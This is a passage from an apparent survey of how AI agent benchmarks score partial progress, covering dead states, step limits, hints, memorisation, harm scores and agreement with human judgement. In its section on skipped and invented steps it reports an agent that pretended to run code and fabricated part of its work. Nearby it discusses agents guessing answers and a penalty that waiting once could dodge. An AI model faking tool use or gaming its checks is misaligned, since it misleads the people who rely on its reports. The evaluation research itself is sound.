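Now suppose there is only one seed. The agent raises a juvenile plant, goes to the workshop and comes back to find the plant dead. The agent is now in a dead state, meaning it can no longer complete the task, though the run continues. The highest-so-far rule gives this run 0.8. Final-state scoring, which considers only the state in which the run ends, gives it 0.2 for the soil. A third rule gives zero to any run in which the task has become impossible.

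The table compares this agent with two others.

| State at the end of the run | Highest so far | Final state | Zero if impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living juvenile plant, but no steps left | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dead plant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Pot of soil, with the seed still in its jar | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The highest-so-far rule gives the same score whether the plant lives or dies. Final-state scoring distinguishes the two outcomes, but it gives the agent that nearly grew the plant the same score as the agent that only filled a pot. The zero rule ranks the agent with the dead plant last, although that agent showed more skill than the one that never planted anything. An evaluator can keep all of this information by reporting both the highest and the final score. The difference between them, 0.6 for the dead plant, is the progress the agent lost.

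Dead states are common in text environments. Of the five families of games that Cui and colleagues collected, only ALFWorld has none, so an agent that leaves an egg in the wrong place can pick it up again. In ScienceWorld, an agent can destroy the substance it is working with. An object that gets too hot catches fire and burns to ash unless the agent puts the fire out.

### How papers score a failed ScienceWorld run

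Many ScienceWorld tasks end with a choice that the agent can't undo. In the metal fork task, the agent must choose the blue box if the fork conducts electricity and the green box if it doesn't. In Wang and colleagues' sample run, the score is 0.7 before this choice and rises to 1 when the agent chooses the blue box. An agent that builds the same circuit but chooses the green box has given the wrong answer after doing most of the task correctly.

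Wang and colleagues mention that runs can end in failure, but their paper describes no penalty for it. In the simulator they released, however, an agent that commits to the wrong object ends the run with a score of −100, while a perfect run scores 100. A dead plant brings no such penalty, because the run continues. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes the built-in score as "monotonic-max", meaning it keeps its highest value. The agent therefore keeps the points it earned while the plant was alive.

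*One STEP at a time* (2024) records the highest positive score the agent reached before its mistake, so the agent with the green box would get 70 points. It also gives the agent five attempts at each task, with a memory of earlier attempts, and reports the best score. An agent that scored 70 once and 10 four times would have a reported score of 70 and an average of 22.

*Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) scores a run that is unfinished after 150 steps by the points the agent has accumulated by then. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) counts a run as a failure unless the built-in score reaches its maximum.

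These choices can greatly change a result. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of ten attempts at the fork task, and in the other six it builds the circuit but picks the wrong box. Its average is 82 if each failed run keeps its highest score, 40 if each failed run gets zero, and −20 if the evaluator averages the simulator's raw scores. Anyone comparing ScienceWorld averages from two papers needs to know which method each paper used.

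### For and against keeping the best score

The highest-so-far rule measures what the agent was able to do. An agent that raised a juvenile plant must have found the seed, planted it and watered it for a while, even if the plant later died. A researcher who wants to know which skills a model has would lose this information by scoring only the dead plant.

The rule also leaves agents free to explore. In an adventure game, the player often learns what a lever does by pulling it. If every setback lowered the score, an agent that tried nothing risky could outscore one that was learning how the game works.

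*Playing With AI* gives some evidence from Zork I that scoring zero for dying can penalize models for getting further into a game. In its tests, a run ended when the player died. ChatGPT 5.2 made the least progress, but its runs were long because it often repeated useless commands without getting killed. The Claude and Gemini models reached more dangerous parts of the game, where they were more likely to die, sometimes through bad luck.

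The case against the rule is that the person who set the task receives the final state. Partial work can be valuable when someone else can finish it, as with the two bars of soap, but nobody can finish growing a plant that has died. The person may even be worse off than before, because the only seed is gone.

The rule can also mislead a developer. Two agents may both average 0.8, one because it runs out of steps with a healthy plant and the other because it forgets to water. More steps would help the first agent but not the second, and the progress rate does not distinguish between the two cases.

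The highest score an agent reaches is a reasonable measure of its ability, but the final state matters more for judging its usefulness. Regularly losing progress is also evidence about an agent's ability, since a task such as growing a plant includes keeping the plant alive.

### Scores that can fall

*Playing With AI* explains that Zork deducts points for setbacks. A player who dies, for example, loses ten points. The paper uses the score at the end of the run.

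Deductions cover only the losses the designers chose to punish. In one run of Zork, Claude dropped its lantern in a maze to mark the way and later entered a dark area with no light. The game deducts no points for dropping a lantern, so the score didn't reflect that Claude had made the rest of the game much harder.

Two benchmarks from 2026, both outside text games, use other methods. *OSWorld 2.0* applies its checkpoints, an average of 27.25 per task, only to the final state of the computer, so their order doesn't matter. This suits tasks that change while the agent is working. In one, the agent files an expense claim, and an email that arrives partway through changes what it has to do. If an agent had a correct entry before such an email and failed to update it, a highest-so-far rule could still give credit for the old entry, but a check of the final state would not.

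Scoring only the final state still leaves a gap between partial and complete work. The best agent in *OSWORLD 2.0*'s tests, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. If completed tasks score 100%, its failed runs averaged about 43%, so they left a good deal of correct work in place, at least by the benchmark's checkpoints.

The other method records losses at the step where they happen. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed agents on 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. They divided each task into subgoals and checked after every step which of them the evidence confirmed. If P(t) is the share of subgoals confirmed after step t, the progress made in that step is

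Δ(t) = P(t) − P(t − 1)

Δ(t) is positive when the agent makes progress and negative when it loses progress, for example by leaving a correct page or overwriting a valid entry. For the agent with the plant, the changes would be +0.2 four times and then −0.6 when the plant dies, which add up to the final-state score of 0.2. In general, the changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the signed record includes the information in the final-state score and also shows when the loss occurred.

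A correct move can receive a negative value. In the tower puzzle, the formula would give −0.5 for lifting block A off block B, which was the right move. Gan and colleagues describe the negative values as a record of regression, including "unnecessary backtracking", but someone has to look at the run to tell whether the backtracking was necessary.

Gan and colleagues also identify agents that finish a task and then keep acting. They record the first step at which every subgoal holds. If the run later counts as a failure, reviewers check whether the finished state lasted and whether the agent gave the required answer. This helps them separate errors in the automatic scoring from errors by the agent. Under the highest-so-far rule, an agent that completed every subgoal and then spoiled the result would have a progress rate of 1 even though the run failed.

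*Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated science problems, gives a score of zero when the agent breaks certain limits. In one problem, exactly one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the agent can test any group of samples together. It has five tests, which is just enough if each test halves the number of suspects. A sixth test ends the run with a zero, and so does an experiment outside the safe limits in other problems. The agent's instructions include these rules. A zero is easier to defend here than for the dead plant, because staying within the limits is part of the task and breaking them could be dangerous in a real laboratory.

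### When the agent can go back

In *TextQuests*, the agent can recover a lost position by typing "restore" and the number of an earlier step. If it dies at step 200 because of a bad decision at step 150, it can return to step 149 and choose differently. The mistake uses up some of its step budget but doesn't lose it the game.

This makes the highest-so-far rule much easier to justify. An agent that has passed 40% of the checkpoints and then reached a dead state can return to its best position with one command, so its highest score describes a state it can still reach. In the ScienceWorld example, by contrast, the agent cannot recover the juvenile plant.

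After 500 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 made over 10% more progress with the command than without it, and the smaller Grok 3 Mini made 6% more. *TextQuests* finds that the benefit grows with the model's ability. This may be because an agent has to recognize that it is stuck, and work out where it went wrong, before it can choose a useful point to return to.

ScienceWorld has only a weaker form of this. Cui and colleagues point out that the agent can issue a command to reset the game, which gets it out of a dead state but sends it back to the beginning. Some of the weaker agents they tested got stuck restarting the game repeatedly. Under the highest-so-far rule, such an agent keeps its best score from before the resets, even if it ends the run with nothing done.

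*Playing With AI* told its models not to restart Zork I, so its results and those of *TextQuests* come from different tests, even though both include that game. Playing without saved games is closer to many real jobs, where an agent can't undo a mistake such as sending an email to the wrong person.

### Harm that progress leaves out

An agent can also reach a checkpoint by doing something harmful, and the harm doesn't affect its progress rate. *TextQuests* therefore reports harm separately. It uses labels from earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who marked harmful actions in the games and rated how bad each one was. The harm score for a game is the sum of these ratings for all the agent's actions, and a model's harm score is the average over the 25 games. An action can count as harmful even when the story gives the player a good reason for it.

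Models with similar progress rates can have very different harm scores, which a table of progress rates alone would not show. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 had progress rates of 31.2% and 30.9%, but their harm scores were 30.4 and 18.7.

A low harm score doesn't necessarily show good judgement. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest score without hints, 7.4, but it also made the least progress, 4.8%.

Progress is capped at 100% and becomes harder to earn as the puzzles get harder, while harm has no cap and increases with every harmful action. The definition of harm includes all the agent's actions, even those it later undoes. If an agent attacks someone, restores an earlier position and attacks the same person again, both attacks should count.

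*TextQuests* extended its tests of five models from 500 to 800 steps. The next table shows the results without hints. The last two columns give the harm per step, assuming that every run used all 500 or 800 steps. This is true of the first 500, since no model had finished a game by then.

| Model (2025, no hints) | Progress at 500 and 800 steps | Harm at 500 and 800 steps | Harm per 100 steps, first 500 | Harm per 100 steps, last 300 |
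|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8%, 41.2% | 17.2, 26.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| o3 | 30.9%, 35.7% | 18.7, 25.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7%, 27.4% | 16.0, 26.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2%, 25.4% | 15.9, 39.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9%, 21.1% | 12.0, 17.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 2.2 points of progress in the last 300 steps, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. At the earlier rate, longer play would have raised the harm score to only about 25. The rate more than doubled, which didn't happen with any of the other models.

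The published averages don't explain why the harm score rises as the model plays. *TextQuests* reports that agents repeat old actions more often as the history gets longer, and an agent that kept repeating a harmful command would add to its harm score each time. A few games could account for most of the increase, so the averages don't show that the model generally becomes more harmful as it plays.

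*TextQuests* recommends dividing harm by the number of steps when comparing runs of different lengths. GPT-5's harm score of 26.2 after 800 steps looks much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 15.9 after 500, but their rates per 100 steps are almost equal, at 3.3 and 3.2. A rate can also mislead, because an agent can lower it by adding harmless steps. If an agent takes another 500 harmless steps after a 500-step run, its rate halves but its total harm stays the same, so readers need both figures.

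*OSWorld 2.0* also keeps safety separate from progress, in reports on how agents handled sensitive parts of a task. Nobody then has to decide how many checkpoints would make up for a harmful act, but a ranking by progress alone does not count the harm.

### Skipped and invented steps

Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that neither accuracy nor partial credit for correctness shows whether an agent skipped a critical check or pretended to use a tool. They propose a second score for compliance, which is the share of required steps that the agent actually carried out. A language model judges each step from the log, and in a weighted version, missing a risky step lowers the score more.

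One task was to add up the points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a particular race. Its checklist had twelve items, such as looking up the race calendar and using code to calculate the total.

| Model | Weighted compliance (out of 100) | Correct answer? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Yes | Added up the points without running code |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97 | No | Made a reasoning error when selecting the drivers |
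| o3-mini | 25 | No | Skipped the calendar, named the wrong race and pretended to run code |

The two failures would count the same if only accuracy were measured. For a developer, they are very different, because GPT-4.1 mini did nearly everything it was supposed to do, while o3-mini fabricated part of its work.

The two measures can also differ over a whole set of tasks. On 15 questions from GAIA, a collection of research questions for AI assistants, o3-mini answered 40% correctly and GPT-4.1 mini 33%, but their weighted compliance scores were 44 and 70. The accuracy gap is only one question, which is weak evidence that o3-mini is better at finding answers. The compliance gap is larger and appears again on five questions that Gritta and colleagues wrote.

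A compliance score depends on someone's idea of the right procedure. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for missing a required step in a sum it got right, and many users wouldn't mind the omission. Gritta and colleagues reply that the step was mandatory in this test, whether or not it should have been. Their reasoning makes sense in a hospital with a fixed protocol. In an open-ended game, scoring against a strict procedure would again penalize an agent for melting ice on the counter instead of using the stove.

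Invented steps are less of a problem in text environments, as long as the scoring program searches the game's replies. An agent can write that it has measured the temperature, but the thermometer reading appears only if it gives the right command. Skipped steps are harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues note that an agent that already knows metal forks conduct electricity could solve the fork task without a full experiment. They therefore included a version with an invented substance, such as "unknown substance B", so that the agent can't know in advance whether it conducts. Even then, an agent that guesses between the two boxes will be right about half the time.

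*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* tries to discourage such guesses during training. If a task requires an experiment and the agent earns at least half of the score without one, it receives only a quarter of the reward. It receives half the reward if its score rises above zero, never improves again and ends below the maximum. The program counts any of seven commands as an experiment, including "connect", "mix", "pour" and "wait", so an agent could avoid the larger penalty by waiting once and then guessing.

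## Step limits, shortened tasks and hints

An agent playing Zork I that reaches the cellar under the white house and then stops can score 100% in one evaluation and 10% in another. The score depends on what the evaluator counts as finishing the task, how many steps the agent gets and what help it receives.

### Four ways to score Zork I

A player who knows the way can reach the cellar in eight commands: walk north, walk east, open the window, climb in, walk west to the living room, move the rug, open the trap door and go down. Ma and colleagues end their task there, so their agent only has to find the hidden passage under the living room. They shortened all their Jericho games so that each has at most 15 subgoals, because the full games need 50 to 300 steps and the models of the time could keep only a limited history in the prompt.

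In the original game, the same eight commands earn 35 of the 350 points, 10 for entering the kitchen and 25 for reaching the cellar. Cui and colleagues keep the full game and its points but stop the agent after 100 steps. *TextQuests* allows 500 steps, counts checkpoints instead of points, and tests each model once with the official hint booklets and once without. *Playing With AI* reports the raw points after 500 moves, or earlier if the player dies or the model replies "I give up", which only the Claude models did.

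| Evaluation | What earns credit | Step limit | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Steps towards the hidden passage | 30 | The agent can get into the house and find the trap door |
| Cui and colleagues | The game's own points | 100 | At about 29%, the agent keeps pace with a walkthrough |
| *TextQuests*, no hints | Checkpoints on the way to the ending | 500 | The agent can solve most of the necessary puzzles by itself |
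| *TextQuests*, with hints | The same checkpoints | 500 | The agent can apply written hints to its own situation |
| *Playing With AI* | The game's own points | 500 | The agent has collected most of the treasures |

The best model in *Playing With AI*, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 points, or 21% of the maximum. An agent that typed only the eight commands would score less than half as many points but get 100% on the shortened task, so comparing the two percentages would rank the agents in the wrong order.

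Shortening the game was still reasonable in 2024, when most of the models that Ma and colleagues tested could not finish even one shortened game. But a full score on the opening of Zork I does not measure how a model would handle the maze, the thief or the other later puzzles.

### What a 100-step limit leaves out

Cui and colleagues list the share of points a walkthrough of each Jericho game earns after a given number of steps. The next table converts their figures for Zork I into points and compares them with a hypothetical agent's score of 50.

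| Steps allowed | Walkthrough's share of all points | Walkthrough's points | The agent's 50 points as a share of the walkthrough's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.0% | 63 | 79% |
| 100 | 29.1% | 102 | 49% |
| 200 | 41.7% | 146 | 34% |
| 300 | 77.4% | 271 | 18% |
| 400 | 100% | 350 | 14% |

The agent has 14% of the game's points in every row. That would be a good result after 50 steps but a poor one after 400. The top agents in *TALES* earned less than half of the 102 points that the walkthrough reaches by step 100.

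Across all the Jericho games, the walkthroughs earn 57% of the points in 100 steps. The best agent in the 2025 paper, which used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.4%, or about 24% of the walkthroughs' score (13.4 divided by 57). This comparison assumes that both averages weight every game equally. The 57% does match a plain average of the per-game shares that Cui and colleagues list. It isn't a strict maximum, though, because another route might collect points faster than the walkthrough.

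Dividing one average by another also hides large differences between games. In more than a third of them, the walkthrough earns every point within 100 steps, so the limit puts no points out of reach. In Anchorhead, a long game, the walkthrough earns only 11% in that many steps. Suppose an agent scores 10% on one of the short games and 11% on Anchorhead. Its average score is 10.5% and the average reachable score is 55.5%, so it seems to have earned 19% of the reachable points. But it earned 10% of the reachable points in the short game and all of them in Anchorhead, which averages 55%. As with floor scores, each game's score should be corrected before averaging.

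The limit also lowers the overall *TALES* score, which averages 122 games, 54 of them from Jericho. An agent that got full marks in the other four families and kept pace with every Jericho walkthrough would score only about 81%. On Microsoft's later *TALES* leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 leads with 58.7% overall at medium reasoning effort. At high effort, o3 has the best Jericho score, 16.1%, or about 28% of the reachable points. The leaderboard lists no models from 2026, so these scores reflect what agents could do in 2025.

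The full total is the right denominator for measuring how close agents are to finishing these games, which makes 13.4% the relevant figure. The reachable total is better for judging how well an agent used its 100 steps. A single correction doesn't change how models rank on the same test, because it divides every score by the same number. Correcting each game separately can change the ranking, because it gives more weight to points in long games.

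Neither figure predicts what the agent would do with more steps. A higher limit helps only if the agent can use the extra steps, and many can't. In *Playing With AI*, ChatGPT spent some of its 500 moves going back to a mailbox it had already emptied. More capable models kept making progress for longer in *TextQuests*, so they would probably gain the most from a higher limit.

A very low limit also causes problems, because a small mistake can use up many of the allowed turns. Entropic Thoughts' *Evaluating LLMs Playing Text Adventures* gave 2025 models 40 turns in 9:05, a short game about an office worker's morning, and counted how many early achievements they reached. Claude 4 Opus wrongly concluded that it had left its wallet behind, got back into the car to fetch it, and finished with 73%, behind the cheaper Claude 4 Sonnet with 80%. It might well have caught up with another ten turns.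 The gap is also small compared with the variation due to chance, since six runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same game scored between 53% and 86%.

Entropic Thoughts considered letting agents examine objects without using up a turn, because stronger models tend to look around more. It dropped the idea because examining things is probably part of how those models get further, so it is fair to count those turns. It also doesn't try to make 100% reachable. Some of the games split into branches near the start, and no player could visit every branch within the turn limit. The percentages can therefore be used to compare models, provided the branches offer similar numbers of achievements, but a score of 40% doesn't mean that the agent earned 40% of the achievements a player could reach within the limit.

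### Commands, hints, maps and notes

Evaluators also differ in how much they help the agent. Cui and colleagues give almost no help. They prompt the agent to finish the game with the highest score, to reply with one short phrase, and to try the "help" command when stuck. Ma and colleagues let the agent ask for a list of all currently valid commands. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, *BALROG* describes the valid actions at every step and adds instructions for the particular game.

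A list of valid commands saves the agent from guessing which of millions of phrases the parser will accept. It can also give away the answer to a puzzle. The trap door in Zork I is under a rug, and the player has to think of moving the rug. If "move rug" appears on a list of 20 commands, the agent can find the trap door by trying each command in turn.

A single sentence of instructions can have a similar effect. In ALFWorld, the agent can carry only one object at a time, but the game never explains this. When an agent with full hands tries to pick up something else, the game gives its usual reply, "Nothing happens". Cui and colleagues found that the most common type of failure caused by the game's uninformative replies was that agents picked up an object of little use and didn't realise they had to put it down before taking the one they needed. Stating the rule in the prompt removes that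 obstacle, but the evaluation then no longer tests whether the agent can work the rule out.

The booklets in *TextQuests* help with individual puzzles. They don't contain a walkthrough. Each puzzle has a series of hints, often cryptic at first, and the agent has to work out which ones apply to its situation. Four results from 2025 show how unevenly models benefit:

| Model (2025) | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Gain in points |
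|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.6% | 15.9% | 5.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 score almost the same without hints, but 23 points apart with them. Scores with hints can't be calculated from scores without them, so subtracting a fixed amount would not make an agent that had hints comparable to one that didn't. The test with hints also measures whether a model can find and use the relevant passage in a long document.

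General advice seems to help less. *Playing With AI* compared a minimal prompt with a long one based on the game's original manual, which covers movement, combat and the need to put treasures in the trophy case. The long prompt brought no improvement, although five runs per prompt are too few to rule out a modest one. The result probably differs from that of *TextQuests* because the manual doesn't help with any particular puzzle. Entropic Thoughts found that hints made surprisingly little difference, but leading questions in the prompt helped a lot by keeping the model on track.

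That prompt had been adjusted by testing it with Claude 4 Sonnet on the game 9:05, which may have favoured this model. Adjusted for each game's difficulty, Claude 4 Sonnet's lead over GPT-5 Chat was nine percentage points over the first four games and fell to two points when three more were added. With so few games, the change could be chance, but it would also be expected if the prompt especially suited Claude 4 Sonnet and 9:05.

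Maps have less predictable effects. In *zork-bench*, Aiken (2026) had models play Zork I for 500 turns under three conditions: without a map, with a tool for drawing their own, and with a complete map from the start. The models could also take notes. They all discovered rooms at a similar rate when they drew their own maps, but their rates differed widely with the complete map. Kimi K2.5 did about equally well in all three conditions, and a GLM model did rather well without any tools. Aiken suspects that the complete map takes up too much of the prompt. These results measure only room discovery, and an agent can walk through many rooms without solving a puzzle or collecting a treasure.

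*TextQuests* excludes outside tools because it is meant to measure the model's own reasoning. That makes sense for comparing how well models reason over a long history. But people who played Zork in the 1980s drew maps on paper, and no one would deny that they finished the game. An agent at work will usually have notes and other tools too, so a test without them may underestimate what it can do.

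*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished NetHack in September 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 game turns. NetHack is a long, difficult dungeon game drawn with text characters, and it is one of the games in *BALROG*. As far as Kenny could find out, no language-model agent had finished it before. The agent had a great deal of help. It could read the game's source code, kept its memory in files and wrote helper programs for the tedious parts. GPT-6 Astra, not Kenny, built all the software around the model.

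This is strong evidence that an agent can now finish a very long game played through text. However, it is not a *BALROG* score, and it doesn't show how far the same model would get with only a list of commands and the latest observation. In January, earlier models struggled with software that Kenny had built by hand. Both the model and the software have changed since then, so comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much each change contributed. The agent could also send several moves at once, so a limit of 100 steps would allow it far more play than it would allow an agent that types one command per step, unless the evaluator counted game turns.

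Comparisons are safer when one evaluator runs every model with the same aids. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* gives this as an advantage of the organisation's AI Dashboard, a set of leaderboards for which it tests the models itself. Tables that collect results from different papers need more care. Wizwand's *Text-based Game Playing on Jericho*, a page of published results, lists 73 points in Zork I for a method called APEX in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 earned 75 points in *Playing With AI*, but the APEX entry is for 50 episodes per game. If an agent can learn from dozens of earlier attempts, its score is not directly comparable with one from a fresh run.

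### Memorised walkthroughs

Players have been publishing solutions to Zork I for decades, and language models learn from text on the internet, so an agent might reach its first subgoals by remembering a published solution. This can inflate scores most on shortened tasks. An agent that remembers the eight commands for finding the hidden passage gets full marks on the shortened task, but only 10% of the points in the full game.

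Models show clear signs of knowing the game. Cui and colleagues found many references to Zork in the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and strongly suspect that it and other models saw transcripts of the game in training. Aiken describes models that walk into the loud room, where noise drowns out the player's commands, and immediately type the correct solution, "echo", which few newcomers would think of at once.

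This knowledge doesn't help them much. In one run in *Playing With AI*, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the maze "has a specific solution", but then planned to try directions systematically or drop items to mark its path. The top agents in *TALES* earned less than half of what the walkthrough earns in 100 steps. Before the main tests, Cui and colleagues had the models play a version of Simon Says, in which the agent receives a list of 100 commands and has to repeat them in order, and kept only models that scored at least 90%. A model that could recall the whole walkthrough of Zork I should therefore have been able to carry it out, so the low scores suggest that models remember fragments.

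Remembering fragments of a solution can greatly affect a progress rate, so *Playing With AI* goes too far in taking its low scores as a sign that the models had seen little or nothing of the solution in training. An agent that remembers the solutions to three puzzles and works out none can score higher than one that remembers nothing and works out two, so the final score doesn't show which agent can solve puzzles.

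Aiken's *zork-bench* can test this by changing the facts of the game while keeping its structure. For example, the jewelled egg in the tree becomes a pot of gold under a mushroom. An agent that relies on memory will look for an egg, while one that reads the descriptions should do about as well as before. The drop in score between the original and the altered game would estimate how much of the agent's score came from recall. Some of the drop could have other causes, such as a clue that makes less sense after the change. People who have never played Zork could serve as a check, since they should find both versions equally hard.

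The April 2026 post has no scores from the altered game, which Aiken left for a later post. In the original game, most models collected at most a couple of treasures in 500 turns and found fewer than half of the rooms. Aiken also asked people who were new to Zork to play for an hour. They got no further than the models, and only Claude Sonnet beat them. An hour of play is not the same as 500 turns, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that whatever the models had memorized gave most of them little advantage over beginners.

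Another solution is to write a new game. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a ten-room dungeon in which the player has to find three keys and work out how to turn a rotating room with a crank. Claude Opus 5 finished it with no published walkthrough from decades of play to draw on. However, several articles about the project already existed, and future models may learn from them. A private game stays useful as a test of reasoning only while its solution stays private, which makes it hard for others to check the result.

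## Whether progress rates agree with human judgement, success rates and later results

Even a flawed score can be useful if it agrees with something worth knowing. Researchers can check this by comparing progress rates with people's judgement of the same runs, the share of tasks that agents finish, and later models' results.

### Ratings by the score's designers

Ma and colleagues checked their progress rate against human judgement in eight of their nine environments. For each environment, they collected 60 runs by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-67b. Four of the paper's authors read every run with its task description and, without seeing the automatic score, rated its progress as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The human score for each run was the average of the four ratings.

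The correlation between the human scores and the progress rates was above 0.95 in every environment. A correlation of 1 would mean that all the runs lie on a straight line. The raters also agreed well with each other.

These results show that the formula matches its designers' sense of progress. The check was useful because a faulty text pattern or a badly chosen subgoal could have produced indefensible scores. But the raters came from the team that chose the subgoals, so when they read a run in which the agent takes an egg out of the fridge, they may already think of it as two steps out of four. Someone who only wants the egg in the microwave might give that run 10% or 0%.

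A correlation also doesn't show whether the scores themselves are right. If people gave every run half of its automatic score, the correlation would still be 1. The study therefore doesn't show whether an agent holding a clean egg should score 0.75.

Runs that finish the task or achieve nothing can also produce a high correlation almost on their own. Suppose a third of the runs finish, a third achieve nothing, and the human and automatic scores agree for both groups. In the remaining third, the two scores are each 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, with no relation between them. The correlation over all the runs is still 0.92. The real correlations were higher, so there was probably some agreement about partly completed runs too. A separate correlation for failed runs would show how much agreement there was.

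A harder test is to ask people which of two runs of the same task is better. The model-written checklists of Qin and colleagues matched 73% of people's choices. This figure isn't comparable with a correlation, but it suggests that agreement is harder to reach when the runs are similar.

The raters judged how far each run had got, not whether they would accept the result or whether the agent would have finished with more steps. A run that ends with a dead plant and one that ends with a healthy plant may have got equally far, but only the second can still succeed. To measure value to a user, researchers could ask outsiders to finish each task from the point where the agent stopped, and time them. A run that saved no time would then count for little, however many subgoals the agent had met.

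### How closely the two rankings match

The main results of Ma and colleagues date from 2024, and all 19 models in them are now obsolete. The results are still useful for comparing progress rates with success rates, because every model has both in all nine environments.

Averaged over the environments, progress rate and success rate rank the models almost identically. Only 11 of the 171 pairs of models swap places between the two rankings, and the correlation between the rankings is 0.97. GPT-4 ranks first on both measures, Claude 2 second and Llama2-13b last.

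Ma and colleagues count this agreement in favour of the progress rate. Text-Davinci-003, for example, beat Llama2-70b by 11.7 points on success and 13.4 on progress. They argue that the progress rate confirms large differences like this one and reveals others that the success rate does not show, as with Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b in the first section.

The gap between those two models is larger than the variation between repeated runs on either measure. Their progress rates in the repeats were 22.6% and 19.1%, with margins of 0.2 and 1.9 points. The paper lists an average success rate of 0.6% for Llama2-13b, which seems to be a mistake, since the model's results in the nine environments average 2.0%. Even at 2.0%, the gap to Mistral-7b's 3.6% is several times the variation between repeats.

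That variation comes only from having a model attempt the same tasks again. The open-weight models' scores changed little because Ma and colleagues ran them at settings that reduce randomness. A different set of tasks could change the scores much more.

### Reversals, and whether they exceed chance

In ALFWorld, AgentLM-70b finished more tasks than GPT-4 but had a lower progress rate. AgentLM-70b's developers had trained it on example runs from ALFWorld and WebShop. The next table adds xLAM-70b, another model trained for agent work, and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

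| Model (2024, ALFWorld) | Progress rate | Success rate | Failed-run progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.5% | 43.3% | 39% |
| AgentLM-70b | 58.4% | 50.7% | 16% |
| xLAM-70b | 53.4% | 42.5% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 17.2% | 22% |

The reversal could easily be noise. AgentLM-70b's lead in success is ten of the 134 tasks, and there is a more than one-in-five chance that two equally good agents would differ by at least that much. GPT-4's results also varied a great deal between repeats, with an average success rate of 46.3% (±20.3 points) and an average progress rate of 69.1% (±11.6 points). Ma and colleagues give no margins for AgentLM-70b.

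The evidence that the two models failed differently is stronger. GPT-4's 76 failed runs got 39% of the way on average, and AgentLM-70b's 66 failed runs got 16%. With that many runs, chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap. GPT-4 was the exception, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's failed runs didn't get much further than AgentLM-70b's. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't have AgentLM-70b's specialised training, which makes that training a less likely explanation for the gap, although an agent that has learned a standard route may be lost when it leaves that route.

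Someone who only wanted these chores done had no reason to prefer GPT-4, but its higher progress rate was consistent with its better performance elsewhere. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4 finished 52.2% of the tasks, while AgentLM-70b and xLAM-70b each finished 1.1%.

The two CodeLlama models rank in opposite orders on progress and success over all nine environments combined, as they did on database questions. CodeLlama-34b led CodeLlama-13b on progress (30.0% against 25.8%) but trailed on success (7.6% against 10.0%). About three quarters of the gap in success comes from the two environments with tool-use tasks, where the larger model often left out the "finish" command. In the other seven, the success rates were nearly equal, at 6.8% for CodeLlama-34b and 7.5% for CodeLlama-13b.

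This reversal may also be partly chance. An item-by-item record of the tests by Ma and colleagues covers 867 tasks and counts each task equally, so large environments have more influence than small ones. There, CodeLlama-13b finished 11.5% of the tasks and CodeLlama-34b finished 10.0%. Two equally good models would differ by that much about a third of the time. The gap was larger on database questions, where CodeLlama-13b finished 15 of 60 tasks and CodeLlama-34b finished 8. Those counts alone would not be enough to conclude that the gap is real, but the missing command gives a specific reason to believe it is.

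Progress and success rates can also move in opposite directions for a single model. Ma and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on ALFWorld with and without ReAct, a method in which the model writes a thought before each action. ReAct raised the progress rate from 35.6% to 37.9%, but the success rate fell from 17.2% to 8.2%. A developer choosing by progress rate would have picked the method that finished about half as many tasks. However, the 17.2% may have been a lucky result, since GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 13.5% over repeated runs. Measured against that average, the drop would be about five points, roughly the same as the variation between runs.

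The two measures also respond differently to harder tasks. Ma and colleagues classed the tasks in each environment as easy or hard by the number of conditions the agent had to meet. GPT-4's success rate fell from 65.6% on the easy tasks to 34.4% on the hard ones, while its progress rate fell only from 79.2% to 62.7%. Some of this difference follows from the definitions, since each extra condition is another chance to fail the whole task, but an agent that misses it still gets credit for the conditions it meets.

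On web tasks, two models made slightly more progress when the tasks were harder. GPT-3.5 Turbo's progress rate rose from 49.7% to 50.4% while its success rate dropped from 25.0% to 14.4%. Llama3-70b's progress rate rose from 53.6% to 55.0% while its success rate dropped from 23.3% to 18.1%. WebShop gives credit for near matches, which probably contributed. From the progress rates alone, a reader would conclude that the harder tasks' additional conditions had made no difference.

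### From one generation of models to the next

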